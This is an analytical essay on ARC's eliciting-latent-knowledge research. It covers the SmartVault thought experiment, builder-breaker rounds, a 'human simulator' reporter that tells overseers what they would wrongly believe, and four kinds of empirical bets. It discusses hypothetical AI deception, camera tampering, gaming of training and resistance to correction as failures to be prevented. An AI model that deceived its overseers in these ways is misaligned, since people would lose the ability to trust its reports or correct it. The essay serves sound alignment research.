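# Does worst-case builder–breaker research on eliciting latent knowledge avoid empirical bets?

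## The problem of hidden knowledge and the game ARC plays with it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model can work out facts that its overseers cannot see. Solving ELK means finding a way to train the model to report those facts when asked. Alignment researchers had discussed similar problems for about ten years before *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this one its present form. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano leads.

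The report describes both the problem and a method for working on it. One person proposes a way of training the model, another looks for a plausible story in which it goes wrong, and a single such story is enough to reject the proposal. A proposal that survives should not depend on lucky guesses about what neural networks happen to learn. Yet in *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that the success of ARC's current plan rests mainly on "two big bets". Either these bets are of a different sort from the guesses, or the method still relies on some guesses.

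### The diamond in the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with a toy scenario. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can look into the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is the *predictor*, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. Humans rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video is rated highest.

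People in this arrangement rate a predicted video of the diamond, not what actually happens to it. Most action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow, and one of them may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond when the pedestal is empty. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search would pick that plan.

Christiano and colleagues think that installing more cameras and having them watch each other is a sensible remedy, but they refuse to rely on it. It may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and if it does work, that is "at best an empirical contingency". A human inspector who visits the vault is only one more sensor, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They also dislike the idea that an owner must keep adding sensors to guard the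 diamond against the owner's own AI. Another option is not to build such systems, but they fear that somebody will build them anyway if searching for good-looking futures turns out to be very effective.

The researchers are hopeful because the missing information seems to exist inside the predictor. To predict the camera image correctly after the tampering, a model must have represented the tampering somewhere. The owner also wants to know something quite mundane, which is whether the diamond is still in the room. In a comment under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Ajeya Cotra explained that the theft itself may involve technology beyond human comprehension, but anyone can understand that the diamond is gone.

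### One round, step by step

In ARC's terms, the *builder* proposes training strategies and the *breaker* describes cases in which they fail. One person can play both parts, and Christiano, in *My research methodology* (2021), describes his own work as alternating between them. A round has five steps, and the strategy most people would try first, which the report calls the baseline, is enough to illustrate them all.

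In step 1 the builder proposes giving the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about what is going on. The reporter is trained on questions that humans can answer with confidence. To collect these, the builder has a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything from the video and the list of actions. This AI may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. The builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer these easy questions correctly will keep answering honestly when the questions become too hard for humans. Christiano had described the same idea some months earlier in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). His impression from years of conversations was that a large share of the optimists among machine-learning researchers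 expected some strategy to produce this kind of generalization. The hope has some basis, since the predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

In step 2, the breaker describes a test case, which is a hypothetical world with only the relevant details filled in. Here the relevant details are how the predictor works internally and how the humans who label the training data reason. In ARC's test case, both the predictor and the humans use a Bayes net.

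A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that the probabilities of one variable depend on the value of another. A tiny net for the vault might have four variables: whether a robber breaks in (*b*), whether the diamond is in the room (*d*), whether someone has tampered with the camera (*t*) and whether the camera shows a diamond (*c*). Arrows run from *b* to *d* and *t*, and from *d* and *t* to *c*. Each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it, and the product of the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

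P(*b*, *d*, *t*, *c*) = P(*b*) · P(*d* | *b*) · P(*t* | *b*) · P(*c* | *d*, *t*)

Someone who sees a diamond on the screen can reason backwards by fixing *c* at the value they saw and computing how probable each combination of the other three variables is. This is inference, and in the test case all "thinking" is inference. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers the rest of its own, much larger net, and uses the result to predict the second part of the video. The human labeller sees both parts of the video and the actions, and infers the rest of a different net with different variables.

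Christiano and colleagues do not expect a real network to be this tidy, but the breaker only needs the case to be plausible. They expect real networks to mix rough heuristics, deduction and methods nobody has named. They see no reason why a strategy that works on messy models should fail on a tidy one, and they doubt that messiness makes honesty easier to train.

In step 3, the builder names the reporter they want the strategy to produce in this world, which is the *direct translator*. It converts the values in the predictor's net into values for the human net and answers from those. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable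 to match, without using what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what the translating functions should be, or even why they should exist, and they consider only cases where the right translation is clear.

In step 4 the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. This reporter, the *human simulator*, ignores almost everything in the predictor's net. It runs the human's own inference on only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and answers with what a human would believe after watching. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) gives a reason why training might favor such a reporter. In it, Christiano raised the concern that the simplest way to connect an AI's model of the world to a human's might be through observations, by generating a video from the AI's model and then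 asking which states of the human's model could have produced it.

A little notation shows why the training data cannot tell the two reporters apart. Write *o* for what the human gets to see (the video and the actions) and *z* for the values in the predictor's net. Let *I*(*o*) be the values that a human infers from *o*, and *T*(*z*) the values that come from translating *z*. Finally, let *A*(*q*, *h*) be the answer to question *q* that a human would read off a human net with values *h*. Then:

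- the label in the training data is *A*(*q*, *I*(*o*));
- the human simulator's answer is *A*(*q*, *I*(*o*));
- the direct translator's answer is *A*(*q*, *T*(*z*)).

The label and the human simulator have the same formula. So the human simulator fits the data perfectly whatever the humans believe, mistakes included. The direct translator fits it perfectly only if the humans were right about every question in the set. Christiano and colleagues grant the builder that they were. Even then the best the direct translator can achieve is a tie: both reporters get the same loss, the number that measures how far a model's answers lie from the labels. Take the question "Is the diamond in the room?" in four situations:

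| What happens | Human who watches the video | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber walks out with the diamond in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and hangs a crude picture of it before the lens | No | No | No | Yes |
| A complicated plan swaps the diamond for a fake, and the video looks flawless | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) | No |

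The reporters differ only in the last row, and nobody can add that row to the data because the human labeling it would get it wrong.

In step 5 the builder may try to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by demanding more detail and looking for contradictions, or by arguing that the strategy would learn the direct translator after all. The builder has little to argue with in the baseline's case, because training uses gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters bit by bit to lower the loss, and the loss is the same for both reporters. The builder might reply that direct translation is simpler and that a penalty on complicated reporters would therefore favour it, but that is a new strategy and needs its own round. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and under their rules that is enough to reject the baseline. If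 it found the human simulator, the owner would again have a search procedure that favours any tampering good enough to fool a human.

When the breaker wins, the builder must propose a new strategy, though often the builder can first revise the description of the desired reporter. When the builder wins, the breaker must find a new test case. ARC hopes the game will end with either a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for practical tests, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of.

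A commenter on *My research methodology* summarized this logic as the claim that there exists a proposal that is safe in all plausible worlds. Researchers in programming languages handle statements of this form by keeping a list of counterexamples. They find a candidate that works for every case on the list, look for a new case that breaks it, add that case to the list and repeat. The builder and the breaker do the same by hand, using stories as their cases.

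### Four kinds of bet

The game serves Christiano's aim of preventing egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He says that most techniques against this depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change as they grow. He wanted to prevent it "regardless of how the empirical facts shake out", and put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

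That phrase covers less than it seems to. In the same post, Christiano says he expects most alignment schemes to depend on some quantities we can only learn from experiments. A proposal makes an empirical bet when it needs a claim that could be false and that reasoning on paper has not settled. Such a claim can be about at least four quite different things.

An empirical bet can be about what training produces. The baseline is a pure *bet on training* because it works if gradient descent happens to find the direct translator and fails if it finds the human simulator. Researchers can test such a bet by training models and checking what they learn, although the result for today's models may not hold for stronger ones. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes attempts to shape how models generalize as a promising but strongly correlated set of bets. If very capable models learn to game their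 training however it is set up, all of these attempts fail together. The builder–breaker game attacks bets on training more directly than other kinds.

A *bet on the world* concerns facts outside the model. Relying on extra cameras is largely such a bet, since it works only if some sensor stays out of reach of the tampering. Christiano's method explicitly allows these bets. When every algorithm looks doomed and he can think of no new one, he may add an assumption about the world and discard the failure stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies an unaligned AI would use to gain influence, and so keep pace with it. The rules of the game therefore allow bets, but players must put them off and state them when they make them.

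An assumption labeled as being about the world can actually be a bet on training. One commenter, who thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add assumptions about the world, suggested assuming that a trained predictor is very unlikely to make a particular disastrous error about the effects of disabling its own safety mechanisms. That is a claim about what a network has learned, so it depends on how training turns out.

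A *mathematical bet* is an uncertain claim about computations in general. One of the two big bets of 2026 is of this kind. It is the claim that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) contains a more specific conjecture, that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, there is a way to estimate average behaviour from the weights, without relying on samples of inputs and outputs, that does at least as well as random sampling. Calling these claims "empirical" stretches the word, because a proof or a counterexample could settle them, which is not true of a claim about what gradient descent will find in next year's model. Still, a plan that needs an unproved conjecture fails if the conjecture is false.

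The last kind is the *bet on cost*, which concerns how much a safeguard adds to the cost of training a model. The ELK report accepts only solutions that need little computation beyond what training the system without a safeguard takes, because developers under competition would skip anything more expensive. In *My research methodology*, Christiano acknowledges that someone may have to measure whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unaligned one. The other big bet of 2026 is also about cost. It is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than finding the behaviour by gradient descent. Christiano calls this bet much riskier than the mathematical one and gives it less than even odds. If every behaviour of a network had an explanation but finding one took a thousand times the training budget, the bet on cost would fail even though the mathematical bet had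 succeeded.

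## What counts as a counterexample, and what surviving the game shows

To beat the baseline, the breaker only had to show that gradient descent might find the human simulator, not that it probably would. This makes proposals easy to reject, but the players must still judge whether a story describes the right kind of failure and whether it is plausible enough to count.

### What the breaker has to show

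Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a counterexample only if the breaker argues that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that the model knew it was wrong.

A model counts as understanding a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. For example, if it can predict that people would no longer call the diamond "in the room" once a thief has taken it and left a glass copy, it has what it needs to understand the owner's question.

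An unambiguous error usually concerns something concrete that humans easily understand, and the case has to be a central example, not a borderline one. If the SmartVault recut the diamond to fit a safer mount and the reporter's answer was that the diamond was still there, people could argue about whether that was true, so the breaker couldn't use that story.

Christiano and colleagues think the breaker has the best case that the predictor knows about an event when the predictor correctly foresees the event's observable consequences but the reporter denies that it happened. For example, a predictor that expects the camera to show a diamond because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal very likely understands that the real one is gone.

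These conditions limit what a surviving strategy would achieve, and Christiano and colleagues call the restricted problem the "narrow" version of ELK. If a thief's trick fooled the predictor too, the reporter would say the diamond was there when it was gone. This would not be a counterexample, because the direct translator would make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues also foresee a strategy whose worst cases leave them unsure whether the model made a mistake, and they would consider that a very promising step.

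None of the three conditions refers to probability. Christiano and colleagues write that a strategy has to cope with the predictor in the Bayes net test case "regardless of how likely that is". They defend the case by pointing out that it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible.

### An impossible story and its repair

In the comments under *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said he liked the method but asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", so his bar for accepting one is pretty low. He does dismiss stories in which the model is too weak to matter, for instance because it can't use language or roughly understand what humans want. To rule out any other story, somebody has to find a contradiction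 within it, or between it and something they know about the world.

His most exotic example targets *imitative generalization*, a scheme that searches for a model of the world that a human can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. The search favours models that the human finds plausible and can use to predict the data, such as the next pixel of a video. The hope is that a human with such a model could also work out whether someone is hacking the camera.

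In Christiano's failure story, the AI learns to describe the world in terms of something like atoms. It predicts human behaviour, and everything else, by simulating the atoms, and it has an easy way to read the video data off the simulation. Write *D* for the data and *m* for a candidate model. The search then maximizes something like

score(*m*) = log P(*m*) + log P(*D* | *m*),

where P(*m*) is how plausible the human finds the model beforehand and P(*D* | *m*) is how well it predicts the data. Let *L* be the simulation together with the trick for reading off the video, and let *B* be a set of additional facts about which arrangements of atoms are diamonds or robbers. Adding *B* makes the model less probable, because it now makes more claims, and it doesn't improve the predictions:

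log P(*L* + *B*) < log P(*L*), while log P(*D* | *L* + *B*) = log P(*D* | *L*).

So the search returns *L* alone. The human can now predict every pixel but has learned nothing about diamonds.

One commenter didn't see how this leads to egregious misalignment. They thought the humans would surely notice that they couldn't predict the things they cared about, and would send the AI back to search for another model. A breaker could answer that Christiano also rejects uncompetitive algorithms. He makes this argument about a related scheme, where developers who refuse to use a model they don't trust fall behind economically.

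Christiano himself found a worse problem with the story. A computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that has to include the computer itself, so the story as he first told it is impossible. He allowed himself "a temporary sigh of relief".

Christiano then repaired the counterexample. The AI must treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but it could still use concepts that are lower-level than ours or, more realistically, simpler but alien. The search would again have no reason to add the facts that connect these concepts to diamonds. Christiano concluded that this version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization. Finding a contradiction in a counterexample is therefore not enough to save the builder's strategy, because the breaker may not need the detail that caused the contradiction.

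Simplification can also produce a failure that the real case doesn't have. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide that came mostly out of conversations with Christiano, contains a small example with two cameras. Let *d* mean that the diamond is in the room, and let *h*ₓ and *h*ᵧ mean that someone has hacked camera *x* or camera *y*. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked it:

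*x* = *d* OR *h*ₓ
*y* = *d* OR *h*ᵧ

A reporter that answers with *d* is a good direct translator. One that answers with "*x* AND *y*" is bad, because it answers yes whenever both cameras show a diamond. Suppose that a single hack *h* always takes over both cameras. The formulas for *x* and *y* both become "*d* OR *h*", which stays the same if *d* and *h* are swapped. No method that uses only these formulas can tell a diamond from a hack.

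The guide's writer asks what structure the simplified model is missing, rather than hastily concluding that ELK is impossible. One possible answer is a link that ties the word "diamond" to *d* and not to *h*. Under the breaker's own conditions, a model that understands the question must contain such a link, but the two formulas do not.

### How much detail a story needs

The guide's writer admits that rejecting an algorithm because of a story takes a lot of judgement about what is plausible, and recommends distrusting the feeling that an algorithm is "intuitively broken" until one can say exactly why. Christiano and colleagues allow vague counterexamples as mathematicians allow informal proofs, because people could make them precise if they had to. If they tried to make one precise and failed, they would take it as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

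Christiano acknowledges that the comparison with mathematics has a limit. A theorist who says that an algorithm is slow on some graph can write down the whole graph, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree, because the details that matter can often be precise. For example, if the story is about a model that has learned to reason by logical deduction, the breaker can specify the formal language and the order in which the model searches for proofs.

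Another commenter tried to place Christiano's standard on a scale with five levels:

| Level | When the researcher accepts a scheme |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | Someone can tell a story about how it works |
| Typical-case alignment | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case alignment | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
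| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | In addition, someone can write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter put Christiano on the worst-case level but wondered how stable that position was, since it turns into ordinary paranoia if the standard of plausibility is loose and typical-case alignment if it is strict. Christiano didn't think he needed a firm line between worst-case alignment and paranoia. He thought the most plausible remaining failure may become less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously out of the question. He considered the security mindset a more distant stopping point for the same method, and said that the further one goes, the more he expects experiments to replace this kind of theory.

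The border between typical-case and worst-case alignment matters more for empirical bets. A researcher can say that an outcome is possible without estimating what networks tend to learn, but saying which outcome is most likely requires such an estimate, which is a bet on training. ARC can reject proposals without these estimates only as long as its standard leans towards paranoia.

If the bar is this low, though, one very general story might defeat everything. A commenter who was preparing a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* raised this objection. The basic worry about machine learning is that nobody fully controls which patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how these behave in new circumstances, and it seemed that the breaker could give this as the answer to any proposal. Christiano replied that he wanted a description of how something bad happens, so the story should end with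 something bad happening. The commenter then supplied one:

1. Developers train a model with some algorithm.
2. They fail to consider some circumstance that could arise.
3. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider and fails in this one.
4. The circumstance arises, and the model fails.

Nothing in the story contradicts anything we know. Christiano said he basically starts from such a story. He then asks what about the rule and the circumstance makes the model kill people, and he keeps adding details until he either finds a contradiction or feels convinced that someone could fill in the rest. A model may have a billion parameters, so he can't do this forever, and after a limited number of steps he has to accept that the story seems plausible enough. The commenter accepted this but doubted that they could reproduce his intuitions about when to stop.

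I think the objection is right about the rules as ARC usually states them. If the four-step story counted as a counterexample, the builder could never win. So a counterexample can be quite unlikely, but it needs considerable detail, and how much is enough depends on the judgement of the person playing.

A commenter named Ofer offered a story somewhere in between, directed against every competitive scheme that trains helper models to make or check other models. Suppose no model is both capable enough to be a useful helper and weak enough for researchers to be sure it is safe without another helper. Then at some point they must train a dangerous helper with nothing to check it. Ofer compared this to evolution, which seems to have produced no creature with both properties between the first mammals and humans. This story is more specific than the four-step story because it identifies what is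 missing, but it doesn't describe how the helper becomes misaligned.

### From "we found none" to "there is none"

To reject a proposal, the breaker needs one plausible story in which it fails. To establish that the proposal is safe in the worst case, someone has to show that it doesn't fail in any plausible story. Researchers can report only that it doesn't fail in any story they thought of, and those may be a small fraction of the plausible ones.

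Someone who rejects a strategy therefore claims very little. Christiano rejects the plan of training on human ratings of predicted videos even though he considers it "far from certain" that a model trained this way would ever hack the cameras. He is wrong only if that story is impossible, in which case ARC gives up a strategy that might have worked. Mistakenly accepting a strategy could lead people to deploy a system that deceives them.

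The version of the game used in programming-language research ends when the search for another counterexample turns out to be unsolvable. A program may be able to establish this, whereas ARC's breaker can only run out of ideas, which doesn't show that no counterexample exists.

Failing to break a strategy with the old counterexamples is weak evidence that it works, as one of ARC's early rounds illustrates. The builder proposes that a trusted human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the data. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the answer wrong and scores worse in training than the direct translator, so the strategy handles the counterexample that defeated the baseline. But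 then the breaker describes a reporter that reasons as well as it can with human concepts and checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but it still fails when the AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

How much confidence a failed search deserves depends on how good the searchers are. Let *c* be the probability that they find a plausible failure if there is one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine out of ten proposals at this stage have such a failure. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a failure exists anyway is

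0.9(1 − *c*) / (0.9(1 − *c*) + 0.1).

This is 82% if searchers catch half of all failures (*c* = 0.5), 47% if they catch nine in ten (*c* = 0.9) and 8% if they catch 99 in 100 (*c* = 0.99).

So the step from "we found none" to "there is none" is a *bet on the search*, which is different from a bet on training, the world, mathematics or cost. The bet is that if a plausible failure existed, the researchers would have thought of it by now. Anyone who relies on a proposal has to make this bet, but the proposal can work without it, because a safe algorithm is safe whether or not anyone has looked for failures. The four-step story describes a failure in circumstances that nobody considered. Refusing to count it as a counterexample keeps the game playable but doesn't make that failure any less possible.

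Christiano's history with *iterated amplification* gives some idea of how such searches go. In this scheme, AI assistants help humans supervise a stronger AI by breaking hard questions into easier ones. Shah recalled people objecting around 2016 that it would struggle with tasks such as translation if the humans knew only one of the two languages, and Christiano remembered discussing that example in 2016. But until mid-2017 Christiano thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions. He said the delay arose because he had moved to more applied work and because it had not been clear to him exactly what a system needed to be safe.

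This case shows that a researcher can hear a serious objection and take more than a year to see how much it matters, so a breaker may underrate a correct failure story. It doesn't measure *c*, because Christiano says he probably never reached a point where he had no failure story for the scheme.

Another commenter pointed out that Christiano was looking for an algorithm for which nobody *can think of* a failure, and that such an algorithm might still have one. Christiano replied that the difference would matter only once they had such an algorithm, which felt a long way off. At that point "the game kind of flips around", and researchers would try to explain why no failure story is possible. If they succeeded, their argument would replace the bet that the search had missed no failures with premises that others could examine. If they didn't, they would have to keep working on both sides while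 giving more priority to applied work.

### Whether cryptography is a good omen

Christiano uses cryptography as a precedent for research that starts from stories. Early cryptographers asked how someone might learn something about a secret, and their stories only gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its content. Wei Dai, a commenter with a background in cryptography, asked why the analogy didn't make Christiano a lot more pessimistic. Cryptographers have exact definitions and proofs, but attackers have still broken systems with security proofs by doing something the proofs did not cover.

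Christiano thought these failures had a less worrying explanation. As he understood it, nobody expects a security proof to exclude every attack; theorists can usually describe ways to break a practical system, and the builders leave the weaknesses in because they have other priorities. He strongly expected that people had described hypothetical attacks on the systems in Wei Dai's examples before those systems were built, at least where the systems had received formal scrutiny. He also guessed that he, as a layperson with a theoretical background, could find attacks on almost any existing system that its proof didn't cover.

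As a test case, he suggested SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. He proposed comparing the theoretical model in a published security proof with a modern implementation to see whether there is an important weakness, whether people already know of it, and if not, whether an interested layperson could find it or only an expert could. He guessed that people already knew of one.

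If Christiano is right, cryptography is evidence that people who tell failure stories do well and that *c* may be high. But his reply consists of expectations, which a historian of security could check by taking a list of successful attacks on systems with proofs and looking for each attack in earlier publications. The bet on the search would look better if most of the attacks were there, and worse if many had surprised everyone. Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases in which people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

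He also resisted the analogy because cryptographers have to withstand adversaries who already exist, while alignment seemed to him more about not creating an adversary, and he wasn't sure that the two games behave alike. I think surviving ARC's game shows less than a security proof in one respect, because it rules out only the failure stories that someone told, while a proof rules out every attack within its model, including those nobody has imagined. The breaker is free, however, to tell stories that no fixed model would contain.

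### The experiments that have to follow

Christiano doesn't claim that the game makes experiments unnecessary. In *My research methodology*, he says he expects, at best, convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure story, rather than a literal proof of safety. Experiments could still reveal failures that nobody anticipated. More realistically, they could reveal places where real systems don't quite match the picture on paper, which researchers would then have to check for failures.

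Researchers may have to measure what models can do, as well as the overhead of alignment, because a scheme may need models that can predict some aspects of human preferences "easily enough". Christiano considers this unusually easy to check, since if the models of 2021 could do a task, later ones probably can too. He would be thrilled with a scheme that depended on a few well-defined quantities of this sort, so that researchers could study how they change as models grow. Even if theory produced a good algorithm, he thinks the applied work would exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. He gives perhaps even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work will matter.

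Wei Dai asked what else Christiano would do before letting such a system become potentially superintelligent, and whether he would want "alignment proofs" like the proofs in cryptography. Christiano wanted proofs of whatever properties can be proved, along with demonstrations of how the system could fail if a key claim were false. He also wanted to run the system on inputs that people had designed to make it fail, and to change the training in ways that seem as bad as possible while the argument for safety still applies. These changes to the training are a good test of the argument. If a training method is supposed to be safe whenever certain conditions hold, experimenters can choose the worst setup that meets those conditions. If the model then misbehaves, either the argument has a gap or one of its premises is false.

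He would also test other claims that people had established with similarly structured arguments. This comes closest to testing the bet on the search, because it shows how often such reasoning fails in cases where researchers can check the result. These tests can only use the models available at the time, so researchers would still have to judge whether arguments that hold for those models will hold for much more capable ones.

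## The assumptions granted before the game starts

Christiano and colleagues assume answers to several hard questions before the builder proposes anything. Many of these assumptions, such as perfect training labels, make the builder's task easier. A strategy that fails even with perfect labels won't be fixed by adding mistakes to them, so the breaker has a stronger reason to reject it. But if a strategy succeeds with perfect labels, its developers still have to find labels that are good enough.

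An assumption that makes the builder's task harder has the opposite effect. If a strategy works within a strict limit on resources, its success doesn't depend on that limit being realistic, but a strategy that fails only because it exceeds the limit might still work for somebody willing to use more.

| What the players take as given | Which side it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A correct translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones exists | Builder | Whether one exists for real networks |
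| People can recognize clear cases of knowledge without defining it | Both: the breaker needs no definition but may use only clear cases | Unclear cases |
| Training labels contain no errors | Builder | How to make errors rare enough |
| Debate and amplification work as well as anyone could hope | Builder | How to make them work |
| Simple models stand in for messy networks | Both: the breaker gets cases that are easy to analyse, and the builder can ignore harder ones | Whether messy networks behave the same way |
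| Learned optimizers can wait | Builder | An unknown share of the difficulty |
| Narrow, concrete answers are enough for safe deployment | Builder | How to get from honest answers to safe actions |
| A solution may cost only slightly more than ordinary training | Breaker | Whether rejected strategies work at a higher price |

### Whether a correct translation exists

The direct translator has to translate the predictor's variables into the human's, which Christiano and colleagues picture as two steps. Both sets of variables correspond to something in reality, which is why the predictor's predictions are good. A correct translation goes from the predictor's variables to reality, and from there to the human's variables. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new strategies, ARC also imagines that such a mapping exists but admits that it doesn't know how to carry it out.

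To show a case where the right translation is beyond dispute, Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. In their example the predictor knows these rules and assigns probabilities to whole histories of the grid. Humans see only how many cells are alive in large blocks. They explain the counts with objects such as a "D", which has five cells and moves diagonally, but they don't know that a D is a particular pattern of cells. To find the probability that a D is at place *x* at time *t*, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories *g* that contain the pattern there and then:

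P(D at *x* at time *t*) = Σ P(*g* | observations), summed over every *g* with the pattern at *x* at time *t*.

One case like this is enough for a breaker, but not for a builder. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the model's concepts are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours, and people might not recognize them as concepts at all. If no correct translation existed for such a network, no training strategy could find one.

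Later researchers have had to grant the same point. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize ELK with diagrams of cause and effect. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest, in their definition, if the agent's own model makes *y* at least as probable as any other value *y*′:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent observes).

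This makes sense only if *Y* is a variable in the agent's model, so they assume that the model and the real environment have the same variables. They leave open what honesty would mean for a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model".

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relies on the stronger assumption that a linear function turns the strengths of the model's features into the strengths of the human's. If the situations that people understand are varied enough, they determine this function for all other situations too, much as two points determine a straight line. If the function could take any form, no set of easy cases would be enough to determine it.

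The assumption that a translation exists has some empirical support. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) notes that people manage to talk to each other, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts humans can interpret, and that different networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. But nobody has the mathematics to guarantee this convergence, as the paper acknowledges. It then gives conditions on an agent's concepts under which translation is certain to be possible. This theorem handles part of the problem mathematically, but relying on it still requires a bet that training will produce networks that satisfy the conditions.

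### Recognizing knowledge without defining it

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until somebody has solved ELK. Instead, they list signs that together make a convincing case that a model knows something. Besides conditions on the question and the answer, they look for something in the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and helps the model achieve a lower loss.

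Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears an hour later. A predictor with an internal value that tracks the theft can predict that the camera will show an empty pedestal through the tear. If that value were wrong, the prediction would be worse. If a reporter attached to this predictor outputs that the diamond is safe, a lack of information in the predictor is unlikely to explain the error.

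Because the list isn't a definition, a builder may accept every sign on it and still argue that the model didn't really know. A rejection therefore depends on human judgement, though only in cases that the players find clear. A solution would also have to handle the unclear cases, unless people can safely ignore them.

### Perfect labels, ideal assistants and a small budget

The two reporters do equally well in training until a label is wrong, which favours the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this for robustly capable agents, meaning agents that do as well as possible on their training objective however their environment changes. If the person or mechanism evaluating the answers makes mistakes with a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up imitating the evaluator.

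Christiano and colleagues know that some researchers regard such errors as the main obstacle, but they set them aside because they see many promising ways to reduce them. They also argue that a strategy which favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect will tolerate a few errors. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that training minimizes the reporter's error rate plus λ*R*, where *R* is a regularizer, a penalty on some feature of the reporter such as its complexity, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the direct translator has an error rate of ε and the human simulator has none. Training prefers the direct translator if

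ε + λ*R*(translator) < λ*R*(simulator),

which means that ε < λ(*R*(simulator) − *R*(translator)).

If the translator has the lower penalty, training can prefer it despite some errors in the labels. Otherwise, even perfect labels won't be enough. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only agents that do as well as possible on the evaluator's feedback, because the regularizer is designed to favour a reporter that does slightly worse on it.

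The labels may need to be almost free of errors. A strategy that needs 10,000 labels can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, but one that needs a billion labels might require an error rate below one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only if a human finds it clearly worse than an alternative. Developers could also look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour on hard questions, and recheck or discard them.

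Another suggestion is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and to drop the label if the human becomes unsure. But a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people unsure of anything. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would use something like amplification or *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. They have only assumed that these methods work, so one assumption would depend on another.

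Christiano and colleagues let the builder make a generous assumption, that AI assistants do science for us and describe the results as honestly as they can. The breaker still wins, by supposing that gradient descent can produce some knowledge with less compute than any process people can follow. For example, they compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second model might take much more compute. If the assistants' compute is limited, the predictor may contain knowledge that humans never gain, and a plan could exploit that knowledge to tamper with the camera.

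This rejection depends on the limit on training costs. The formal problem statement also requires the model to run in a similar time and do about as well at its original task. ARC expects that people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or help from AI, but not within that budget. A developer with far more money might therefore succeed with a strategy that ARC has rejected.

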